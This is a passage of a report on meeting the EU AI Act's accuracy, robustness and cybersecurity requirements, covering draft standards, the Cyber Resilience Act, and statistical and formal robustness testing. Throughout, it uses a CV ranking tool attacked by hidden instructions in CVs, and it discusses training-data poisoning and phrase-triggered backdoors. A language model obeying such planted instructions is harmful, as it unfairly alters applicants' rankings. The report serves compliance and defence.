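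According to StandICT.eu's profile *Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug*, the expert who chairs the cybersecurity group has also contributed to the risk management draft and to planned parts of prEN 18229 on accuracy and robustness, because of the many dependencies between them. The committee is also preparing a technical report on how the standards relate to one another. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* says the report will contain no requirements or guidance, and that following it won't give a presumption of conformity.

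### Are the criteria objective?

According to its scope, the cybersecurity draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. For the ranking tool, the goal might be that hidden text doesn't affect scores, and the solution is the filter. Objective criteria, which Article 15 lacks, would let the company and an inspector reach the same verdict from the same test results.

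Not every description of the project includes the promise. Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, lists a preliminary project with a review that closed in March 2024, and the scope given there doesn't include it. The proposal that BSI published does include it. A project page from DIN's *Artificial intelligence* leaves it out and says only that the document should support organisations in meeting product regulations. This wording is undated, so it could be older or newer than the scope in the May 2026 draft.

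The contents list gives some reason for doubt, because neither the section on generative AI nor the one on acceptance criteria can be much longer than a few paragraphs. In DIN's edition, the generative AI section shares a page with the end of the section on model flaws and the start of the testing clause. The acceptance criteria section shares a page with red-team testing and the first three sections on documentation.

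A section of a few paragraphs seems unlikely to contain separate limits for surgical robots, face recognition and recruitment software. It could still be strict, since one sentence is enough to set a limit. The drafters may also have put criteria elsewhere, such as under the 25 headings in clause 10 or in a section of clause 5 called "Required outcomes".

The criteria may well be procedural. "The provider set a limit before testing and stayed within it" is objective because anyone can check the dates and numbers. But a company that allows one doctored CV in five to succeed could meet that criterion, as could one that allows one in a hundred. The risk management draft's use of "objective" permits this, since the draft requires criteria but lets the provider choose the level.

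As a middle course, a standard could let each provider set its own limit but specify the test method, for example by requiring a minimum number of attacks, testers who know how the defence works, and a comparison with the same system without its defences. The results from two recruitment tools would then at least be comparable, and an authority could see which provider had set itself a lenient limit.

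*Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, a related draft written for the Cyber Resilience Act, organises such criteria differently. It splits steps of its risk management into input, requirement, output and assessment criteria, so a reader knows where to find the test of whether a manufacturer has done a step properly. These sections are also short, so the layout alone doesn't prove that their content is more demanding.

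### The case for flexibility and the case against it

The draft standard states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that following it doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. It adds that security techniques for AI are still evolving and are more mature for some types of system than others. Where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure if it can justify the choice in the technical documentation.

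A standard that required one particular filter for hidden text would be out of date as soon as applicants found a way around it, and a revision could take years. Defences also suit some systems better than others. The company behind the ranking tool can't retrain the language model it buys, so it couldn't meet a requirement to train the model against attacks, but a second check on the extracted text might work just as well.

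People who build software have also pressed for standards they can use. Rob van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, argued that involving practitioners keeps standards practical and fair and avoids an "ivory tower". OWASP is a network of software security specialists whose material on AI went into the draft, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, identifies van der Veer as one of the standard's editors. He made the remark in a message to OWASP's board about publicity, so it is better evidence of the drafters' attitude than of whether the standard is practical. He also reported that the working group had approved a version by February 2025, fifteen months before the public enquiry.

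The objection is that the exception could make the rule ineffective. "Reasonably attainable" appears to let a company take cost into account, which the stricter wording of Article 9(5) may not allow. A company might write that a better defence was too expensive and keep its simple filter. If the EU cites the standard and this counts as following it, the presumption of conformity would put the company in a stronger legal position than it has today, even though it hasn't improved its filter.

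The flexibility is riskiest for systems that providers assess themselves, such as the ranking tool, because no notified body can reject a weak justification before the systems go on sale.

The Commission could reduce the problem when it assesses the finished standard, because its checklist rules out arbitrary choices. The drafters could also require a justification to include evidence, such as test results showing that the alternative works about as well as the measure it replaces. The clauses missing from the sample may already require such evidence.

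The national standards bodies' responses to all this in the enquiry aren't public. The comment page for the British edition, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, shows no comments, although people could also email them. The OWASP AI Exchange, which van der Veer founded, credits 17 people with reviewing the "EU AI Act standard" in the summer of 2026, more than half of them based in the United States. Its list of contributors doesn't include their recommendations.

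## What counts as evidence of robustness without a robustness standard?

The draft cybersecurity standard deals with attacks. The robustness standard, meant to cover accidental errors and faults, is much further behind. A provider that must show in December 2027 that its system copes with such errors and faults will probably have to choose its own methods and defend them.

### How robustness became Part 5

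In February 2026, JTC 21 had a single draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. ETUC reported that the working group had reviewed the last objections on 28 and 30 January and was about to send the final text to the Commission. By August, Part 2 covered transparency, and robustness was a newly registered project.

The standards bodies' catalogues show the steps in between:

- On 11 March, Serbia's standards body approved a project for a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Both subjects had been in Part 1 until then.
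- On 28 May, Part 1 went to enquiry with logging as its only subject, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.
- By July, transparency had become Part 2 and human oversight was alone in Part 3.
- On 4 August, robustness started again as Part 5, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN gives the same date for accuracy, now Part 4.

The committee gives no reason in any of these entries. The Commission's review was the next step after February, so its comments may have stopped the joint draft, but that is a guess. A shortage of experts may also have contributed. A participant wrote in an undated StandICT.eu call, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, that the committee was "urgently looking for experts" on these two subjects. The call cites the Commission's first standardisation request, so it probably dates from before June 2025, long before the split.

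Part 5 has no public enquiry date either. Part 1 was due to go to enquiry on 12 February 2025 and went more than fifteen months late. Part 5 has less than sixteen months between its registration and 2 December 2027 to get from first draft to citation. A new rule could help a little. From early 2027, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, new standards in general can skip the final vote, as the most delayed AI drafts already can, but only if the committee makes no technical changes after the enquiry. A first robustness standard seems unlikely to meet that condition, given how many comments the quality management draft attracted.

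The old number can still mislead people. DIN lists a Part 2 draft, dated January 2027, under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document on transparency, so the title is probably a leftover. A company that orders this draft to prepare its robustness tests will most likely receive rules on what to tell its customers instead of test guidance.

### Three families of methods

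In the meantime, a provider can take its methods from ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks by ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. Part 1 is an overview, Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3, still a draft in early 2026, covers statistical methods. CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 1 in December 2023 as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), but only as a technical report, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

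The ISO/IEC (2021) overview sorts methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. A provider can use statistical methods to measure whether performance stays within a limit when conditions change, and formal methods to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. Each type gives only a partial indication of robustness.

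The overview also sets out a six-step workflow in which the provider states its robustness goals, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system has met the goals. The plan is a written protocol, similar to a clinical study protocol, that explains why the tests are needed, how they are designed and how the team will keep records.

If the system fails, the team returns to an earlier step and may change the metrics as well as the system. This is normal in development, but a company could also try one metric after another until its system passes. A file with only the final round would not show the earlier failures, so the failed rounds belong in the file too, with the reason for each change.

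### What statistical tests can show

The draft of Part 3 is the most useful of these documents for a company like the maker of the ranking tool, because it describes how to measure robustness numerically. The version that was out for international ballot until April 2026 describes three measures that a provider can compare with a limit (ISO/IEC, 2025). The results in the table are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Example for the ranking tool |
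|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance on normal inputs minus performance on altered ones | The tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of text CVs and 84% of scanned ones, a drop of 6 points |
| Failure rate | Share of altered inputs on which the system misbehaves | After the testers add one typo to each of 1,000 CVs, 30 scores move by more than five points, a rate of 3% |
| Violation probability | Estimated chance that a random disturbance breaks a rule | In a simulation of scanner defects, about one scan in 50,000 moves a score by more than twenty points |

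The provider sets the limit before the test, and the system passes if the result is below it. Under the draft, the provider must justify the limit in its documentation and record the conditions the system is meant for, the disturbances it tested and how it selected or generated the test data. It must test disturbances one at a time where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. A coffee stain or a crooked scan might be harmless alone, but a CV with both could be unreadable.

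The test data can consist of minimal pairs, which are two versions of the same input that differ only in the disturbance. If a stained CV scores 58 and the clean copy scores 71, the stain caused the difference. Comparing stained CVs with clean ones from other people would show the stain's effect less clearly, because the applicants differ too.

The choice of measure matters for a tool that judges individuals. Suppose typos change thirty people's scores, fifteen up and fifteen down. The tool may still agree with the recruiters 90% of the time, so the performance drop would be zero and the tool would look robust. The failure rate would reveal the thirty changed scores, so a company that reports only the performance drop leaves out what an applicant would care about most.

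A result of 30 failures in 1,000 means the true rate is probably between 2% and 4% for CVs like those in the test, but it is almost no evidence about other CVs. The draft illustrates the difference with a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Testing it with background noise measures its robustness inside its intended domain, while testing it on Austrian German measures its robustness outside that domain. A company that sells its ranking tool in Ireland could likewise test Irish CVs with scanning errors, and separately test CVs from Portugal. The second test wouldn't commit the company to supporting Portuguese CVs, but the employer would know what to expect when one arrives.

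Under the draft, whether 3% is good enough depends on the limit the provider sets. The provider has to take account of the task, the context and good practice when setting it.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

A formal method can support a much stronger claim because it covers every input in a range, including untested ones. The ISO/IEC overview lists several ways to prove how far an input can change before the output changes. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a single formula that gives this distance for classifiers using a related technique called randomised smoothing.

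Take a face-recognition system that has to decide which person is in a photo. To the computer, the photo is a long list of brightness values between 0 and 1. The system makes many copies, adds random noise to every value in each copy, and asks the model to identify the person in each one. It then returns the most common answer. The formula gives the certified radius R of this majority vote:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

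Here σ is the strength of the noise (its standard deviation). pA is the probability that the model gives the most common answer for a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. The system estimates both from the votes, rounding pA down and pB up to be safe. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve.

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two positions are about 2.33 and −2.33. The difference is about 4.65, and multiplying it by 0.125 gives a radius of about 0.58.

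This guarantees that no change to the photo smaller than 0.58 can alter the vote. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each brightness value. Someone could change a single value by 0.57, or a hundred values by 0.057 each, and the system would still name the same person. The guarantee holds whether a faulty sensor or a skilled attacker made the change. Ordinary testing can't establish such a guarantee, however many photos the company tries.

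The certificate also doesn't cover changes as large as those caused by putting on patterned glasses or turning the head. Glasses that change 1,000 brightness values by 0.5 each produce a change of about 15.8, some 27 times the radius. Turning the head changes even more values.

A certified radius also measures stability, not accuracy. If the system has mistaken one person for another, a certified radius means the system will make the same mistake when the photo changes slightly. A file that lists certified radii therefore needs to include how many of the certified answers were correct.

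The formula certifies only the majority vote, so the provider must use the vote in the product as well, which can mean running the model thousands of times for each photo. The system estimates the probabilities from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance, perhaps one in a thousand, of being wrong. Each certificate applies to one photo, so the file can report only how many test photos reached a given radius.

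More noise can increase or reduce the radius. Doubling σ to 0.5 would double R if pA and pB stayed the same, but the model is less accurate on noisier photos. If pA fell to 0.8 and pB rose to 0.2, R would shrink to about 0.42.

None of this transfers easily to the ranking tool. A CV is text, and adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that can reverse its meaning. Researchers have defined similar safe distances for text, and *Lost in Vagueness* cites one that measures how far words can be substituted before a classifier's output changes. That would help with some spelling variants, but not with a missing page. For a large language model that the company can access only through a supplier's interface, a proof about the whole tool is probably infeasible for now.

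### Trials and expert judgement

Empirical methods include field trials, testing after the fact and benchmarks. The ranking tool's makers could ask three recruiters to use it for a month alongside their normal work and note every ranking that looks strange. They might discover that many applicants photograph their CVs with a phone, which nobody had thought to simulate.

The recruiters' evidence is weaker, because three other recruiters might notice different things. According to the ISO/IEC overview, empirical results are not necessarily reproducible, so a provider usually needs statistical tests as well. The two methods work well together, because the recruiters find the problem with phone photos and the engineers then photograph 500 CVs to measure the failure rate.

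### What Spain's guide adds

Like the Spanish guide to technical documentation, its companion on robustness, AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), is non-binding. It follows the same six steps as the ISO/IEC overview. It is out of date in naming the old prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but its advice on testing doesn't depend on that draft.

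Under the guide, providers should choose which properties matter for their system before they choose metrics. Stability and sensitivity both concern how much the output may change when the input does. Relevance concerns whether the right factors drive the output. A ranking tool that consistently scored people by the length of their CVs could be very stable and still fail on relevance.

The first of two hypothetical systems detects false reports, and its most serious error is to dismiss a true report as false. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, makes new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, and checks whether the classification changes.

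This test is easy to run and repeat, but random changes are crude. If the software replaces "stole" with "borrowed", the classification should perhaps change, and the test would count a correct response as a failure. A provider that copies the method should have someone check a sample of the altered texts, or restrict the changes to typos and synonyms.

The other system ranks employees for promotion, so it is similar to the CV tool. For each property, its provider sets a threshold and builds a separate test set from data it didn't use in training. It finds no suitable formal method, so it combines statistical and empirical ones. It stores the results of every test round in version control, next to the version of the model it tested. An inspector could use such a record to see whether the provider improved the model or only moved the threshold.

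Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA is stricter and says that a provider of a high-risk system must verify both local and global robustness. Local robustness means that small changes around known inputs don't upset the result. For example, a picture of a car is still classified as "a car" when someone rotates it by five degrees. Global robustness must hold for all possible inputs in the valid range. This is a demanding requirement, because only a formal method can show that a property holds for every input, and the guide's own promotion system doesn't use one. A provider in the same position should explain why it couldn't prove any global property and show how widely it tested instead.

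The guide also covers matters that a team focused on the model could easily forget:

- **Hardware:** The provider should test on equipment with the same memory, speed and numerical precision as the live system. If the customer installs the software, the instructions should state the minimum equipment.
- **Missing data:** The promotion system flags employees with less information on file than average, so that staff can fill the gaps. It also produces an alternative ranking that estimates what is missing.
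- **Safe failure:** The system alerts a person when robustness falls too low. If nobody responds within a set time, it shuts itself down.
- **Restoring data:** The provider keeps backups and can track how many restorations went wrong.

For the ranking tool, the advice on missing data is the most valuable, but it also needs the most care to apply. If a scanner loses the second page of a CV, an alert lets the recruiter ask for it again. An estimate based on other applicants would fill the gap with a work history that isn't the applicant's own. The company would do better to adopt the alert and leave out the estimate.

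### Can one standard cover every system?

Even a finished Part 5 might leave many of these choices open. *Lost in Vagueness* contains the fullest argument that the standard must leave them open if it has to suit every kind of system.

The first question in the argument is what should stay stable. The provider of a filter that picks safe videos for children wants to be sure that whatever gets through is harmless, even if the filter also blocks many harmless videos. A shop using a system to detect thieves may prefer to catch nearly all of them and accept false alarms. A drop in performance therefore means something different in each case. The second question is what the system has to withstand, which depends on its use, its data and the type of model.

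Two studies tested neural networks that detect disease in medical images, but their tests had almost nothing in common except the measure they used. One study tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both compared the classifier's AUROC, which shows how well it separates patients who have the disease from those who don't, before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays.

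The two groups may have run different tests because they were interested in different questions, so the comparison supports less than it seems to. Hospitals differ in how they prepare tissue samples, and somebody could tamper with an X-ray, so both classifiers arguably need both kinds of test. The kidney study also used data from one source for training and from another for testing. A general standard could require every provider of image software to consider both kinds of test, even if it didn't specify how large a drop is acceptable.

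The paper proposes standards in layers. General standards would set the shared terms and principles. Standards for each field would list the likely disturbances, their causes and suitable tests. The European standards bodies would maintain a repository linking those risks to current methods, benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes. Providers could suggest new methods and share their experience there, and their contributions would inform later editions of the standards.

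According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre instead wants a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. But it also expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for providers to select tests. The paper calls this combination hardly feasible. It also notes that the Commission, in its first request, allowed specifications for particular fields and expected at least a range of technical options where a standard can't cover every purpose.

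Practical reasons support the Centre's position. A company that sells to hospitals and employers could use one procedure for both, and inspectors would have to learn only one. JTC 21 also has not finished any robustness standard, so it cannot produce a separate one for each area of Annex III before December 2027.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a general standard, requires limits set before testing, suitable test data and a justification for both, whatever the system is for. That would rule out the worst files. A standard for recruitment software could then add what a general one can't, such as tests with phone photos and career gaps, and a maximum share of scores that a typo may change. Both sides are partly right, so it makes sense to finish the general standard first and then write specific ones where the stakes are highest.

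The repository is the more doubtful part of the proposal. It could be quicker to update than a standard, which matters because benchmarks can go out of date within months. But companies have little reason to publish the tests their products failed, and without those, others would learn only what worked. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar catalogue of tools and metrics, but according to the paper it isn't up to date. A European repository would need paid staff to stay current. It also wouldn't create a presumption of conformity.

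The restart may have moved the European work further from this layered model. In the scope of the old Part 2, reproduced in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the committee promised general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields and applications. The scope of the new Part 4 on accuracy, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the document as not specific to any sector and doesn't mention such a method. A scope is only a few lines long, so the method may still be in the full text. If Part 5 is also not specific to any sector and has no such method, the maker of the ranking tool will still have to decide how many scores a coffee stain may change.

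## Which rules cover ordinary software security and bought-in components?

Article 15(5) covers the whole system, so it also applies to an attack that uses an administrator's stolen password. The draft AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so the company needs another way to show that its logins, servers and software libraries are secure.

Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) wrote *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They argued that AI is essentially software, so companies could apply general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 to it with some extra guidance. They were more worried about gaps in those standards, such as the lack of metrics for robustness and of ways to trace where data and AI components came from. They also warned that some security techniques were still too experimental to standardise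 fully.

Since then, legislators have finished the AI Act, JTC 21 has drafted a standard for attacks on AI, and the EU has passed the Cyber Resilience Act. The robustness metrics are still missing from the European standards.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks before sale and deal with its vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. The Act addresses problems such as a weak login or an outdated PDF library.

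Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act offers a shortcut to providers of high-risk AI systems that fall under both laws. The system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions:

- The product meets the essential requirements in Part I of Annex I, which concern its security properties.
- The manufacturer's processes meet Part II, which concerns the handling of vulnerabilities.
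- The EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires.

The shortcut doesn't extend to accuracy or robustness.

The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3). The legislators explain in recital 19 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that they wanted to make the link more visible without changing how the two laws interact. The new paragraph began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. It has little practical use yet because Article 15 doesn't apply until December 2027.

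According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, but the rest of the law applies from 11 December 2027. That is nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start to apply. A provider that launches a recruitment tool on 3 December 2027 should plan to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

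### Does the ranking tool qualify?

The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover the system if employers use it only in a web browser. Addleshaw Goddard explain that the Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act treats an app that a user installs as a product with digital elements. The guidance doesn't treat a web application that the user reaches only through a browser as one, unless it supports the functions of such a product.

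If the company also sold a desktop app or browser extension that sends CVs to its server for ranking, that app or extension would be a product. The server software would be part of that product, because the company wrote the software and the product couldn't rank anyone without it. The company could then use the shortcut, but it would also have to comply with the rest of the law, including the support period and reporting duties.

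Cloud services have their own security law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, known as NIS2. According to recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 covers software sold as an online service if the company providing it is at least medium-sized. A firm with twelve employees would usually be too small. Even for a larger firm, complying with NIS2 does not count toward compliance under Article 42 of the AI Act.

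The maker of the surgical robot can't use the shortcut either, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

The company therefore has to show for itself that the browser version of the ranking tool has adequate conventional security. To guard against the stolen password, it could require administrators to confirm each login on a second device. It could also record every change to the scoring instructions and alert a second employee each time. It could then hire a tester to try to break in and put the report in the file. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would show that the company manages information security systematically, but the tester's report would give more evidence about this particular login.

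### Does the shortcut cover attacks on the AI?

A provider can use Article 12 to show that it meets Article 15's security requirements, but only if it has also addressed the threats specific to AI. Under the third condition, the declaration has to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, which includes protection against data poisoning, adversarial examples and the other AI-specific threats. A company therefore can't just secure its passwords and updates, sign a declaration and ignore hidden text in CVs. If meeting the general requirements were enough, the third condition would be redundant.

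Recital 51 supports the stricter reading. The risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should take account of AI-specific vulnerabilities, "such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks", and of risks to fundamental rights where relevant. The inclusion of fundamental rights matters for recruitment, because a lost interview fits poorly within the Cyber Resilience Act's own definition of risk.

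The shortcut is a bit circular, because a provider that wants to count as meeting Article 15 must first show that it has reached the level Article 15 requires. The shortcut mostly saves the provider from duplicating paperwork. A declaration is a short formal statement, so the evidence has to be in the technical documentation behind it.

A bought-in language model makes the problem harder. Under recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a cloud service designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility is not part of the manufacturer's product. If the ranking app sends CVs to a model on the model developer's servers, the model may fall outside the product that the Cyber Resilience Act covers, although Article 15 of the AI Act still covers the whole system. A declaration that ignored the model could hardly show that the system meets Article 15's security requirements. *EU Cyber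 Resilience Act*, a summary by the consultancy Thomas Murray, mentions possible further guidance on how the two laws interact, so the Commission may clarify such questions later.

The Cyber Resilience Act could be stricter than the AI Act on one point. Under recital 54, manufacturers should sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could use effectively in practice. Language models are known to sometimes follow instructions hidden in documents, so on a very strict reading, nobody could sell an installed version of the ranking tool. It seems more sensible to judge the product as a whole and ask whether an applicant could still exploit the weakness once the filter and the recruiter's checks are in place. But the answer isn't obvious if one hidden instruction in a hundred still works.

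By 27 July 2026, the EU had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Cyber Resilience Act in the Official Journal, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A provider who took the shortcut through that Act because the AI standards are missing would therefore have no cited harmonised standards to rely on there either.

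### Who assesses the product, and in which file?

A provider covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both. The provider of an installed ranking tool would use internal control, which means assessing its own product against Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements without a notified body.

The exception concerns products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical", such as certain network management systems. Suppose a company sells AI that keeps a telecoms network running, which is high-risk because it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The AI Act would let the company assess the product itself. But if the product is in the lower class of important products, an outside body must assess its cybersecurity unless the company has fully applied suitable standards, common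 specifications or a certification scheme. The company will therefore need an outside assessment while no such standards exist. The legislators added this exception so that classing a product as high-risk AI would not weaken its security check.

Under Article 31(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that falls under both that law and the AI Act needs only one set of technical documentation, containing the information each law requires. The security risk assessment may form part of the AI Act's risk assessment, and one declaration of conformity covers all the EU laws that require one. Providers of AI in products under Section A of Annex I also keep a single file, and they may fit the AI Act's tests and reports into procedures they already follow under product law, according to the text reprinted by Eduverse.

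A single file still has to satisfy the stricter of the two laws on each point. For example, if the support period under the Cyber Resilience Act runs past the AI Act's ten years, the provider must keep the file until that period ends. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also include a software bill of materials, a formal list of the software's components. Under the AI Act, Spain's agency only recommends such a list.

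### Could a security certificate replace some of this?

The AI Act has another shortcut, in Article 42. If a high-risk AI system has a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme whose references are published in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate or statement covers them. These schemes come from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a separate law from the Cyber Resilience Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42* shows the text from before the Omnibus, but the Omnibus did not change this rule.

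Article 42 uses "presumed" for certificates and "deemed" for the Cyber Resilience Act. An authority can normally disprove a presumption, while "deemed" suggests that the matter is settled. The difference may be small in practice, because an authority can still dispute whether a provider met the conditions for being deemed compliant, especially the third.

The rule on certificates is of little use to the ranking tool at present, because there doesn't appear to be an EU scheme specifically for AI systems. The first EU scheme, EUCC, covers IT products such as chips and smart cards. An evaluator checks the security functions that the manufacturer claims. That works well for a chip that must keep a secret key, but it is an awkward way to assess a language model that resists most hidden instructions and follows a few.

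New schemes might arrive faster. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act with simpler procedures and a default of twelve months to develop a scheme, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*. Parliament and the Council would first have to adopt the revision, and somebody would then have to write a scheme for AI, so a provider preparing for December 2027 can't count on having one.

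### Standards that help without giving a presumption

The ETSI standard EN 304 223 is easy to mistake for the missing harmonised standard because it is a European Standard on AI cybersecurity, national standards bodies approved it, and its number starts with "EN". Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes the standard's thirteen principles, which cover an AI system from design to end of life. They combine established security practice with AI-specific measures and apply to companies that supply, integrate or operate AI systems, including generative ones.

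It gives no presumption of conformity, because the EU has not cited it as a harmonised standard for the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems and failures in them. It was still at an early stage of preparation when Bezombes and colleagues described it in 2023. It is meant to help organisations understand the possible consequences of such threats, and how to detect and reduce them. Following it gives no presumption of conformity either, for the same reason.

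Both are still worth citing under point 7 of Annex IV, where a provider lists the other standards it has used. The ETSI standard covers indirect prompt injection, which the AI Act doesn't name, so the company can use it to explain why it treats hidden text in CVs as a security threat. An inspector can also use it if a company has no defence against hidden text, because the company will have trouble arguing that the threat was unknown when a published European standard describes it.

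### What the model's developer has to hand over

None of these standards gives the company information about the language model it bought. The company didn't train the model, can't see the training data, and may be able to use the model only by sending text to the developer's servers. Annex IV still requires the company to describe how it used a third party's pre-trained system. Two sets of rules in the AI Act are supposed to get it the information.

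The first is Article 25(4), on the written agreement between a provider and its suppliers. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the supplies this covers. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. It therefore has to cover security, which Article 15 requires, but Article 25(4) doesn't list the security information to include. The company and the developer have to work out the details, and a twelve-person firm will not have much bargaining power.

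The amended Article 25(2) sets duties on documentation, known failure modes and access for testing that are a useful model for the agreement. These duties also apply when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, as when an employer adapts a general chatbot to rank CVs. The original provider can avoid them by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such opt-out, but a developer can still refuse to sell to companies that make high-risk systems.

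The other set of rules applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Under Article 53, developers must give those companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, licence, input and output formats, and how it interacts with outside software. Where applicable, developers must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how they selected it.

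Very little of this concerns security. Annex XII doesn't mention attack tests, known vulnerabilities or defences. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must carry out adversarial testing and document it for the AI Office, but the annex doesn't require them to send the results to customers. A customer could argue that it can't comply with Article 15 without those results, and that Article 53 therefore entitles it to more than the Annex XII minimum. The developer could reply that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets.

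A company that uses a free, openly published model may receive less paperwork, because Article 53 exempts the model's developer from the Annex XII documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. But the company can run the model on its own servers, examine its parameters and test it as often as it likes. The exemption for open-source suppliers in Article 25(4) doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the duty to make a written agreement seems to remain. It is unclear how that would work when anyone can download the model without contacting its developer.

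### What the company can write about a model it can't inspect

The table shows how far Annex XII would take the maker of the ranking tool, and what the company would have to add.

| Question for the file | What Annex XII provides | What the company can add |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone have tampered with the training data? | Type and origin of the data, and how the developer selected it | The developer's account of how it screens data; tests for phrases that raise scores for no good reason |
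| Does the model follow instructions inside documents? | Nothing specific | The developer's attack results, with the prompts it used; tests of the whole tool with doctored CVs |
| Who can read the CVs that the tool sends to the model? | Nothing specific | Contract terms on access, storage and deletion |
| Which version of the model is the tool using? | Release date and related software versions | A right to stay on a fixed version, and notice before it changes |

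The Act's data quality rules may cover only the company's test data. Article 10(6) limits the rules in this way for providers whose development work involves no training of models, and the company could argue that it qualifies because it bought a finished model. The opposing argument is that the system still depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. In either case, the company can't ignore the threat of poisoned data, because Article 15 requires the finished system to resist attacks.

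An entry in the file might read: "We have not seen the training data. The developer told us how it screens data for tampering, but we have not verified this. We added 500 unusual phrases to ordinary CVs, and none moved a score by more than five points. Recruiters also check a sample of rejected candidates." An inspector could learn more from this than from a sentence calling the supplier "trusted", because the entry separates what the company tested from what it was told.

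Those 500 tests would still miss a back door triggered by a phrase nobody tried. The company would have to guess the phrase the attacker chose.

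## Can test results show that a system will resist attacks nobody has tried?

Testing can't cover every phrase an attacker might choose, and the AI Act doesn't require it to. Under Article 9(8), which the data protection consultancy DATUREX reprints, providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and suited to its intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may go wrong, so the legislators evidently didn't expect certainty. Providers can test at any point in development but must test before sale, and Article 9(7) also lets them test in real-world conditions.

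The Act doesn't specify how sure a provider has to be that it has met its threshold. In the invented file for the ranking tool, 4 of 400 hidden instructions in text files (1%) still raised a score, and the company's limit was 8 (2%). But that result could be luck, because a tool with a true rate of 2.3% would let through four or fewer about one time in twenty. At that rate, the roughly 100 hidden instructions the company expects each year would produce slightly more successes than management's limit of two.

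To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, the company can accept at most 3 successes in 400, not 8. With a limit of 8, a tool with a true rate of 3% would pass about 15% of the time, and a company that ran the test five times with fresh CVs would probably pass at least once. Setting the threshold in advance therefore helps only if the company also fixes the number of tests and files the results of every round.

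### What a clean result supports

Suppose the company improves its filter and plants hidden instructions in 1,000 CVs, and none of them changes a score. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000. If p is 0.1%, this is 37%, so a clean test would be no surprise. It is 5% if p is 0.3%, and less than 1% if p is 0.5%.

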